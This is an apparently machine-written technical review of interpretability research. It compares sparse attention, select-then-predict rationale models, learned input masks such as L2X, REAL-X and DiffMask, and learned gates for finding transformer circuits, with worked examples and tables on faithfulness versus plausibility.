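In the smaller of Zohra and colleagues' two models, replacing softmax with entmax in one layer raised the score on the Pascal VOC images from 13.35 to 23.25 with ordinary attention, but lowered it from 45.27 to 42.52 with a variant that compares the value vectors with each other. They explain that this variant already put most of its attention on patches of the right object, so the threshold removed useful weight. In the other cases, entmax moved attention towards patches of the same object. The resulting attention maps look more sensible to a person, which is evidence of plausibility, but they do not show which patches determined the model's answer.

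Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, trained an image model with α = 1.5 in every layer. It scored 48.78 on Pascal VOC, compared with 42.80 for softmax, and classified whole images about as accurately. Su's explanation is that softmax lets information about the whole image spread through patches where it does not belong. If sparse attention reduces this spread, a zero in a later layer would be a better guide to the original patch. But Su tested neither this nor attribution, and used only one model size without repeating the training runs.

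For text, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) proposes a sparsity penalty as one way to make attention resemble human reasoning, so the aim is again plausibility. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues (2026) test faithfulness more directly in *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers*, though they select tokens with a top-k rule instead of entmax. A small network called a gate scores each token's importance. The k highest-scoring tokens go through a part of the model that uses more computation, while a lighter part processes the whole text.

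To test the gate's ranking, they hid the top-ranked 20 per cent of tokens, the bottom-ranked 20 per cent or a random 20 per cent, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, hiding the top tokens lowered confidence significantly more than hiding the bottom ones for every k they tried. When the model instead sent random tokens through its compute-heavy part, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. But the difference between top and bottom tokens was no longer significant, so hard selection alone was not enough to make the ranking faithful.

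Removing tokens was not necessary to pass the test either. A version of the gate that only rescaled them also passed on BoolQ. Hiding the tokens it ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by 0.123, while hiding those it ranked lowest reduced it by 0.010. The same gate failed on BoolQ when Arthanari and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar text encoder, and they could not find out why.

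## Are learned masks over the input faithful explanations?

Sparse attention is a poor guide to the important words largely because it selects among vectors that already mix several words. A model can avoid this by removing words before any mixing. In a select-then-predict model, one network reads the whole text and produces a mask over its words, and a second network predicts from the masked text. A masked word reaches the second network as a vector of zeros, so its content can't affect the prediction directly. The remaining words are called the rationale, and they are meant to be sufficient reason for the prediction.

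Dai and Goebel write that this design guarantees faithful explanations, but the guarantee is limited because the masked words still influence which words the selector keeps.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design. Each word gets a gate zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and training minimises the expected value of

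prediction error + λ₁ Σ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|.

The λ₁ term is an L0 penalty on the number of words kept. The λ₂ term penalises each place where the selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text add a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable, and train the selector with REINFORCE, without labels showing which words are right.

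*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) lists two later ways to train such models: random gates that allow reparameterisation, and deterministic relaxations that score whole selections. Bastings and colleagues used the first method with HardKuma, their stretched and clipped gate.

Both teams used beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. The reviews average 145 words, and for about a thousand of them, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. Precision is the share of selected words that fall in the right sentences:

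| | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words selected | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |
| Precision, highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Precision, on-off gates with REINFORCE | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Precision, HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

HardKuma also predicted the ratings more accurately than on-off gates when both kept little of the text, though a model given the full text did better than both. On film-review sentences with five classes from very negative to very positive, HardKuma scored 45.8 per cent with about 40 per cent of the text, compared with 42.2 per cent for on-off gates and 47.4 per cent for a model with the full text. Annotators had rated most of the words that HardKuma dropped as neutral.

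Bastings and colleagues also applied the gates to the links between the two sentences in natural language inference. Only 8.5 per cent of the links stayed nonzero, and accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.5 per cent.

The precision figures show that the selected words are plausible, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because the annotators marked the sentences without knowing how the model works. High precision is also easy to achieve, because the annotators marked whole sentences. A selector that keeps only the word "the" from a marked sentence gets a precision of 100 per cent.

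Training the two networks together is hard, because the selector learns what matters from the predictor, while the predictor can learn only from what the selector keeps. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and find it worse for small networks. They first train a large select-then-predict model, then train a small one to match both its selections and its predictions. They report that this significantly improves the small model's accuracy on film reviews and two image datasets. But if the large model's selections were misleading, the small model would learn to make the same misleading selections.

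### A mask can spell out the answer

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains both "the" and "a". A selector that reads the whole review can work out whether it is positive, then keep only "the" if it is and only "a" if it is negative. The predictor learns that "the" means positive.

This solution can be better than an honest one by the model's own objective. Take the error rate as the loss, add a penalty of 0.01 per word, and suppose that an honest selector needs six words to reach the same accuracy:

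| What the selector keeps | Average words | Error rate | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six words of opinion | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| "the" if positive, "a" if negative | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "the" if positive, nothing if negative | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |

In the last two rows, the predictor uses only what the selector kept, as the design guarantees. But the mask hides all the words that were the reasons for the decision, such as "dull" or "wonderful". A stronger sparsity penalty makes this problem worse because it increases the code's advantage.

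*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives a similar example: the selector keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. It points out that a selector could encode any opaque classifier's decisions this way, so the two-part design alone does not make a model interpretable. If nobody can tell why the selector chose those words, accepting its rationale is little different from accepting an unexplained prediction.

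Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such codes are optimal under broad conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature. Training sometimes finds this solution. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a method that selects features with Gumbel-softmax samples, on images of handwritten digits. With a single pixel out of 784, it identified the digit 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that saw the whole image. The choice of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to name one of ten digits.

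### Tests and remedies for codes

Jethani and colleagues point out that training a new predictor on the masked inputs fails as a check, because the new predictor can learn the code too. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, instead trains on random masks that keep each feature with probability ½. These masks are independent of the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. In the review example, "the" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so EVAL-X would do no better than chance.

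They also turned this idea into a selection method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains only on random masks, while its selector looks for the smallest set of features from which that predictor gets the right answer. For comparison, they tested INVASE, an existing method with on-off gates, and BASE-X, which is like REAL-X except that the selector and predictor train together. For each method, they used the setting with the fewest pixels that kept accuracy within five points of the full network:

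| Digits | Accuracy, method's own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's performance fell almost to chance. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping few pixels or none. INVASE's drop may have a different cause, since it kept mostly the same pixels for every digit.

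The evaluator also has a weakness, which is that its training includes almost no very sparse masks, because random masks over 784 pixels nearly always keep between 340 and 450 of them. Jethani and colleagues found similar results using separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is practical only with few features. REAL-X's predictor is also trained in the same way as the evaluator, which probably favours REAL-X. The result for L2X is still convincing, because one pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit.

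On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with its own predictor to 54 per cent with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. These rankings are evidence of plausibility, but they don't depend on the evaluator.

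Another remedy adds a third network that predicts the label from the words the selector left out. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) describes this as an adversarial game and credits it to Yu and colleagues in 2019. If the selector keeps only "the", the third network can use "wonderful" in the remaining text to predict correctly, which counts against the selector. The selector therefore has to include the opinion words in the rationale. But it could still add a code to them, and the predictor could rely on the code. So the third network encourages a rationale that contains the evidence, but cannot ensure that the predictor uses that evidence.

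### Masks for a model that is already trained

A code works only if the predictor learns it, so the danger is much smaller when the predictor is already trained and stays fixed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which trains hard concrete gates to explain such a model.

DiffMask first runs the model on the full text and records its hidden states, the vectors inside each layer. A small network reads the hidden states up to a chosen layer and decides which words to mask. The model then runs again on the masked text. Training minimises

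the expected number of unmasked words, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m,

where y is the model's original output, ŷ is its output on the masked text, D measures how far apart they are, and m is the allowed difference. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. The roles are the reverse of those in the density targets for pruning, which fix the number of open gates and minimise the error.

Replacing a word's vector with zeros would assume that the zero vector carries no information, which may be false for a given model. De Cao and colleagues therefore learn a baseline vector b during training and use

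x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b.

A gate of 0.1 still lets some information through, so they use the probability that the gate is nonzero as a word's attribution.

The small network addresses a problem that De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. Suppose a model decides that the list 8, 3, 1, 8, 5 has more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input keeps only a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. But the model had to look at both 8s and the 1 to answer correctly, and the search could drop the second 8 and the 1 only because the answer was already known.

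They built this task as a test with a known answer. The model's first layer marks the digits in question, its second counts them, and it gets over 99 per cent of cases right. By plotting the hidden states after the first layer, De Cao and colleagues confirmed that they separate relevant digits from irrelevant ones. The correct attribution for those states therefore gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1, and nothing to the rest. They measured each method's distance from it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69 on the scale used here:

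| Method | Distance from the correct attribution |
|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Two methods that add noise to the input | 0.18 and 0.24 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

In the five-digit example, giving all the credit to a single 8 would be 0.32 away.

DiffMask's success depends more on its small shared network than on the exact zeros. When De Cao and colleagues optimised a separate mask for each example without this network, DiffMask behaved much like the search and had the same hindsight bias. The shared network has to use early hidden states to predict what the model can do without, so it can't exploit an answer that those states do not yet contain. This protection is probably weaker in the last layers, where the hidden states largely determine the answer.

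The search for small masks was more effective with hard concrete gates than with REINFORCE. On film-review sentences of up to 25 words, where checking every subset was feasible, masks optimised for each sentence were among the smallest possible in 33 per cent of cases with the gates and 9 per cent with REINFORCE.

On larger models, the correct attribution is unknown, so the evidence is indirect. DiffMask removed 46 per cent of the input tokens to the text encoder BERT without lowering the model's score on film reviews (38.3 compared with 37.9). Attributions varied little over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a question-answering example about where the Denver Broncos practised, the passage also named the hotel where they stayed. The small network discarded the hotel only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers. A search for the smallest sufficient input kept only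 the answer, removing even the question.

Another difficulty is that a fixed model never trained on texts full of baseline vectors, so its output on such a text may be weak evidence of how it handles a normal one. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, warn that optimising the input to a network can exploit this, and note that image classifiers can be highly confident about what looks like random noise. Their method for text uses padding tokens as the baseline, because text models learn during training to treat padding as uninformative. It also adds noise while optimising the mask.

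### Masks over the columns of a table

In a table, each row is an example and each column is a feature, such as a patient's age or the activity of a gene. Stochastic gates with Gaussian noise learn one mask over the columns for the whole dataset. TabNet, a 2019 network for tables, instead computes masks for each row, using sparsemax at several successive steps.

A mask that is the same for every example cannot encode the answer, because it carries no information about any particular example. The network with Gaussian gates that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels therefore had to rely on the brightness of those pixels. L2X could classify all ten digits from one pixel only because it could select a different pixel for each image.

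TabNet's masks depend on the row, so they could carry a code. A recent model with similar sparse masks illustrates why accuracy tells us little about whether they do. In *Batch-Invariant Spectral Intelligence for Robust and Explainable Insect Authentication*, Babor, Rossi and colleagues (2026) identified three species of edible insect from the light that ground samples reflect at 136 wavelengths. Accuracy averaged 93 per cent on batches unseen in training, four points above the best alternative. But the model also had a component to remove differences between batches, so the gain is not evidence for the masks. Babor and colleagues used integrated gradients and counterfactual changes to the input to find out which wavelengths mattered.

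Masks that depend on the row can also hide a column that matters for every prediction. Jethani and colleagues generated tables with eleven columns. In one, the label depends on columns 1 and 2 if column 11 is negative, and on columns 3 to 6 otherwise. The selector can read column 11, keep the right group and drop column 11 itself. The predictor can still infer from the group it receives whether column 11 was negative. In their medical parallel, a blood test for heart damage determines which scan is informative, and the explanation would show the scan but leave out the blood test.

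The results on the three datasets were:

| | Column 11 kept | Kept columns that were irrelevant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24%, 31%, 62% | 22%, 20%, 19% | 67.1%, 70.5%, 76.7% |
| INVASE | 41%, 47%, 38% | 1%, 3%, 1% | 71.3%, 71.4%, 80.6% |
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 11%, 6%, 3% | 70.1%, 71.5%, 79.6% |

REAL-X always kept column 11, but it also kept more irrelevant columns than INVASE and was slightly less accurate on two of the three datasets. A user who looked only at accuracy and the number of columns kept would probably have picked INVASE.

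### When two inputs carry the same information

Even a mask that doesn't encode the prediction in its pattern can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose two genes always have the same activity. A model that predicts a disease needs only one of them, and keeping both would double the L0 penalty on them. Training closes one of the gates, and the random starting point may determine which. The zero is faithful in that the trained model ignores the gene, but a biologist would be wrong to conclude that the gene has nothing to do with the disease.

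When the model is fixed, a zero in the mask can also misrepresent how the model behaves. For example, a classifier might label a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb". If a review contains both words, the smallest sufficient mask keeps one and zeroes the other, although the classifier responds to both.

Brinner and Zarrieß deal with this by scoring the complement, the part of the input that the mask removes. For a class c, they minimise

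−log P(c | kept part) + log P(c | removed part) + penalties,

where the penalties favour masks that are small and smooth. The model should recognise the class from what the mask keeps and fail to recognise it from what the mask removes. A simplified version shows the effect. Charge 1 if the classifier misses the class in the kept part, 1 if it finds the class in the removed part, and 0.1 for each word kept:

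| Kept | Cost without the complement | Cost with the complement |
|---|---|---|
| "great" and "superb" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "great" only | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| "superb" only | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

Adding the complement makes the best mask keep both words instead of an arbitrary one of them. Brinner and Zarrieß report state-of-the-art results in selecting the paragraphs that people chose as rationales, which is again a test of plausibility. Their mask values come from a sigmoid and never reach exactly zero, so exact zeros can't explain the improvement. A drawback of the method is that the mask must keep most of a long text when the evidence is spread thinly over it.

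The complement helps less when the selector and the model train together on duplicate genes. Adding the second gene to the rationale would show that it is informative, but the model might still use only the first.

Changing the data is another option. In the beer reviews, drinkers who like a beer's look usually like its smell too, so words about smell help predict the rating for look. The ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent. Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings diverged, and left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent. The high precision in the first table depends partly on this preparation, which requires knowing in advance which features overlap.

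Repeating the training reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. If two genes are exact duplicates, each may be kept in about half of the runs, and a researcher who counts how often each gene is kept could wrongly rank both below a weaker gene that has no duplicate. Treating heavily overlapping features as a group is safer. Neighbouring wavelengths in the insect data usually carry much the same information, and Babor and colleagues draw their conclusions about whole regions of the spectrum, such as those where fats and proteins absorb light.

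### Do compact rationales come free?

Overlap is extreme in pathology, where a classifier may receive thousands of small tiles cut from one microscope slide. For each classifier, Jung and colleagues trained a small selector to find a few tiles that support the right diagnosis on their own, while the remaining tiles do not. They tested this on seven kinds of trained classifier, which they left unchanged, and three sets of slides: two types of lung cancer, different types of breast cancer, and prostate tissue with or without cancer.

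They then revealed the tiles one by one in the selector's order until the classifier reached the right answer with 90 per cent confidence. For comparison, they did the same in the order of the classifier's own attention or selection scores. The table gives the change in the number of tiles needed, so negative numbers mean that the selector found a more compact rationale:

| Classifier | Lung | Breast | Prostate |
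|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL (transformer) | −56% | −32% | −36% |
| ACMIL (several attention branches) | −71% | −34% | −35% |
| ABMIL (attention pooling) | −43% | +191% | +32% |
| CLAM-SB (attention pooling) | −25% | +254% | −2% |
| AttriMIL (attribution-based) | −33% | +93% | +34% |
| ASMIL (hard selection) | +206% | −19% | +144% |
| MHIM-MIL (hard selection) | +31% | +23% | +18% |

The selector helped consistently with only two of the seven classifiers. The largest percentage increases in tiles needed were small in absolute terms. On the breast slides, ABMIL and CLAM-SB needed only about 1.1 tiles in their own order, so a 254 per cent increase brought the total to about four. TransMIL's gains may overstate the selector's benefit, because TransMIL has no tile scores of its own and Jung and colleagues had to construct a substitute.

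High accuracy did not predict whether the selector could shorten the rationale. Simply training the classifier and selector together did not produce compact rationales. When Jung and colleagues tried this, the classifier's performance on validation slides fell by more than 15 points within two passes through the data.

They also tested how well TransMIL could classify slides from 32 tiles. The measure is the AUC, which is 1 for perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 for guessing:

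| | All tiles | 32 random tiles | 32 selected tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Breast | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Prostate | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 |

On the lung slides, random tiles did better than the selected ones and almost as well as the whole slide. Many different sets of tiles are therefore sufficient. A pathologist who sees 32 highlighted tiles shouldn't assume that the rest of the slide was unimportant. Jung and colleagues call the selected tiles candidate rationales for the classifier and don't claim that they are enough for a diagnosis.

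## Can learned gates find the circuit behind a behaviour?

A mask over the input can show which words a model can do without, but not how it processes the rest. To study that processing, researchers put gates on the parts inside a trained model. They usually freeze the model's weights and train only the gates. The parts whose gates stay open are a candidate circuit for one behaviour.

### Closing gates in a frozen model

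A transformer is built from attention heads and MLP blocks, which are small networks that process each position separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and later parts read from that total. This makes the model a graph whose nodes are the parts, with an edge wherever one part can read another's output. Gates can go on the nodes or the edges.

In a standard test, the model completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The model also reads a corrupted prompt with the same form but different names, so every part of the model has a clean output and a corrupted one. Each part's gate passes on the clean output when open and the corrupted output when closed. Values in between mix the two, as DiffMask mixes a word's vector with its baseline.

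Training minimises the difference between the gated model's predictions and the full model's, plus an L0 penalty on the gates. The usual measure of this difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

Haider and colleagues argue that setting the removed parts to zero, or to their average output, gives the remaining parts inputs unlike those they normally receive, so training may find a workaround instead of the mechanism the model uses. Using corrupted outputs is more complicated, but the parts do produce those outputs.

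The replacement also affects which parts seem necessary. Suppose the model's output is a + b, where a comes from a part that detects that a name comes next, and b from a part that identifies which name. On the clean prompt, a = 5 and b = 2, so the output is 7. On the corrupted prompt, a is still 5, but b is 0.

| Replacement | Output without a | Output without b |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted output | 7 | 5 |
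| Zero | 2 | 5 |

When corrupted outputs replace the originals, the gate on a can close without harming the result, although a supplies most of the model's output. When zeros replace them, both gates have to stay open. A closed gate therefore shows only that the circuit didn't need the part's own output on these examples, with this replacement and the other open gates in place. The model may still use the part in other conditions.

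### Which translation heads survive?

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of translation models, so that a closed gate replaced a head's output with zero. They first looked for recognisable roles among the encoder's 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time, and syntactic if it followed a grammatical relation. In one English-to-Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for always picking the most common relative position. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

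The researchers then added the gates and the L0 penalty to the trained model. On news and similar text, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. Pruning removed positional and syntactic heads last, and a model with 17 heads still had every role they had identified. Nearly all the gates ended up almost always open or almost always closed, so the final model could run as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

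The pruning experiment by Voita and colleagues is good evidence that a translation model can work with a few specialised heads, but weaker evidence about what the original model did. The researchers froze the decoder so that the encoder's functions could not move there, but they kept training the encoder along with the gates. The surviving circuit is partly a product of the pruning, because as the number of heads fell, some roles moved to other heads and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

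Training before pruning still mattered. With gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder, the model pruned to 26 heads scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

### Masks that learn the task themselves

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used gates to test what grammatical information the text encoder BERT encodes. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small network trained to predict properties such as parts of speech from BERT's internal vectors. But a probe can succeed either because BERT already encoded the information or because the probe learned the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead learned which of BERT's weights to set to zero, left the rest unchanged, and trained only a simple output layer on top.

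To check how much the masks could learn on their own, they repeated the test on a BERT whose encoder had random weights, and again with random word vectors too. Each cell gives the score for the masks, followed by the score for an ordinary probe:

| | Trained BERT | Random encoder | Random encoder and word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 / 90.3 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 / 76.7 | 54.3 / 54.1 | 39.8 / 42.8 |
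| Names of people, places etc. | 87.9 / 84.8 | 68.1 / 69.4 | 30.8 / 53.3 |

The masks did better than the probe on the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also claim that masks are worse at learning a task on their own, but the table clearly supports this only for the names task with a fully random model. In three of the six comparisons on random models, the masks scored slightly higher than the probe.

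Much of the 87.5 score for parts of speech probably comes from the word vectors, since many words are nearly always the same part of speech. But masks trained to give correct answers can also find a useful subnetwork in weights that never learned the task, which is a risk when using them for circuit discovery. The result for sentence structure is more convincing, because the score rises by more than 30 points when the encoder is trained.

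Masks with a single gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices carry only 72 bits, yet they still did well on parts of speech and sentence structure. The ordinary probe did much worse even with around 20,000 bits. In the trained model, the surviving weights were lowest in the network for parts of speech, higher for sentence structure and highest for names, while in the random encoder they were spread evenly over the layers.

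### Gates on edges

A gate on an attention head can't show which later parts of the model use that head's output. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts a hard concrete gate on every edge, or connection between two parts, of a frozen model. A part's output can then be removed from the input to one later part but kept in the input to another, so the later parts no longer share a single running sum. The program has to store every part's output separately and compute a different sum for each later part, which takes a lot of memory.

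Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty reaching high sparsity with edge gates alone, so they also gave each node a gate that removes all its outgoing edges when closed. They enforced a target sparsity with Lagrange multipliers, as in the density targets for pruning, and raised the target gradually during training. At the end, they used a threshold to set every gate to 0 or 1.

They compared this method with two others on GPT-2 small. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. The table shows results for the name task with 96.6 per cent of edges removed:

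| | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance here. It was also as faithful with 98.8 per cent of edges removed as ACDC was with 96.8 per cent. On simpler tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the methods' results were much closer.

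Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known code. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. This is the most direct evidence that learned gates can find a real mechanism, but the models had only two and three layers.

Their largest model was CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They looked for one circuit when the prompt contained instructions and another when it contained three worked examples. Each cell gives the result with instructions, followed by the result with examples:

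| | Edges | Accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% / 89.3% | 100% / 100% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% / 74.5% | 90.0% / 79.0% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% / 87.3% | 84.5% / 91.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% / 68.3% | 79.8% / 72.5% |

Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 edges suggests that the model handles the two kinds of prompt similarly. However, accuracy makes the circuits look more faithful than they are. With instructions, the first circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate than the full model, but it gives a different answer one time in ten. On a true-or-false task, guessing would match the model about half the time.

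The experiment used 32 high-end GPUs. A thousand edges are still too many to understand easily, and Bhaskar and colleagues manually examined only a small region of the circuit.

### From blocks down to neurons

An edge between two MLP blocks doesn't show which of their thousands of neurons matter. Haider and colleagues put gates on nodes ranging from whole blocks down to single neurons, and train them all together. If a block's gate closes, everything inside it closes too. The gates add only about 55,000 trainable parameters to GPT-2 small.

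They compared their method with Edge Pruning on the name task, the pronoun task and a task with years, in which a war that began in 1743 has to end later than that. The first number in each cell is for Edge Pruning and the second for gates on nodes:

| | Names | Pronouns | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 43% → 76% | 72% → 78% | 75% → 94% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% → 50% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 50% |
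| Edges removed | 94.8% → 93.7% | 98.9% → 94.7% | 98.8% → 99.2% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.169 → 0.466 | 0.070 → 0.337 | 0.044 → 0.048 |
| Accuracy | 95.2% → 95.8% | 98.8% → 98.4% | 97.0% → 99.2% |

The node gates removed far more heads and blocks than Edge Pruning did, partly because Edge Pruning isn't designed to remove whole nodes. The edge comparison puts the node gates at a disadvantage because it treats all surviving nodes as fully connected.

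Accuracy was about the same, but the circuits' predictions were further from the full model's on all three tasks. The loss function may contribute to this, because it combines the KL divergence with a term that rewards a clear lead for the correct answer, however large the full model's own lead is. That term trains the circuit to do the task well rather than to reproduce what the model does.

The method needs much less computing power than Edge Pruning. On the name task it took about 6 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes. Haider and colleagues also ran it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using a single GPU. In a smaller Llama model, the method kept 58 of 512 heads on the name task. Some of the remaining heads in late layers promoted the correct name and others suppressed the repeated one, as in a circuit that researchers had earlier found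 by hand in GPT-2. Five random starts gave very similar circuits, but the gates don't show which of the remaining parts exchange information.

Gates can also be used to look for parts of a model that do harm. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses on-off gates and the straight-through estimator to look for units in MLP blocks whose removal corrects a model's mistakes. It then retrains only those units, about 1.4 per cent of the total for mathematics. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 80 to 91 per cent, but ordinary fine-tuning came within three points of that, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the right units.

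### Learned gates or gradients?

EAP's poor result on the name task leaves open whether learned gates are better than attribution. To see how the methods differ, suppose two parts, a and b, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is min(1, a + b). Either part alone is enough to produce the full output of 1.

EAP multiplies the change in each part by the slope of the output. At a + b = 2 the output is flat, so both parts score 0 and EAP may discard both. A refinement called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the slope on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. The slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so both parts score ½. Learned gates with a small L0 penalty keep an arbitrary one of the two, as they do with duplicate inputs:

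| | Part a | Part b |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | ½ | ½ |
| Learned gates | 1 | 0 |

When a model has a backup for part of a circuit, learned gates leave the backup out. EAP-IG shows that both parts contribute, but not that either alone would be enough. A reader who wants to know everything that contributes to a behaviour may therefore be better off with EAP-IG.

Bhaskar and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which has since done well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *MIB* (2025) introduced this benchmark, which covers both gradient-based attribution and learned masks. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that EAP-IG had the best score for most of the benchmark's models and tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) starts from the benchmark's two best attribution methods and replaces the gradient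 in both with a different rule.

The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness by how strongly the circuit favours the right answer. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model with everything corrupted, and 1 means it matches the full model. Across circuits of many sizes, CPR is the average faithfulness (higher is better) and CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better). If the faithfulness at three sizes is 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the CPR is 1.0 but the CMD is about 0.27.

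This design may favour attribution, which ranks all the edges once and can cut the list at any length, whereas a learned mask usually aims at one size. CPR also rewards circuits for outperforming the model they are meant to explain, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. On the name task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the EAP-IG baseline had a CPR of 5.6, so the average circuit favoured the right name several times as strongly as the full model did. CMD is the better measure for anyone who wants to know how the model works.

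Nikankin and colleagues entered the benchmark's 2025 shared task, a competition to improve on these results. They kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built a circuit from them. For GPT-2 on the name task, they found that 9.1 per cent of edges scored positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, so they filtered out unstable edges when optimising CPR. For CMD, they reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact search for the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

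These changes improved CMD and CPR in four of six tests each, mostly by small amounts. The exact search found sets with much higher total scores, but they were not much more faithful. This suggests that the scores are the weak point. A sum of separate scores cannot represent cases where either of two parts is enough, whereas learned gates at least test parts in combination.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

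Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a faithful circuit has to be a single mechanism. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and looked for one circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, which asks, for example, what is in box D after a list of boxes and their contents. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each circuit contained 5 per cent of the edges:

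| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

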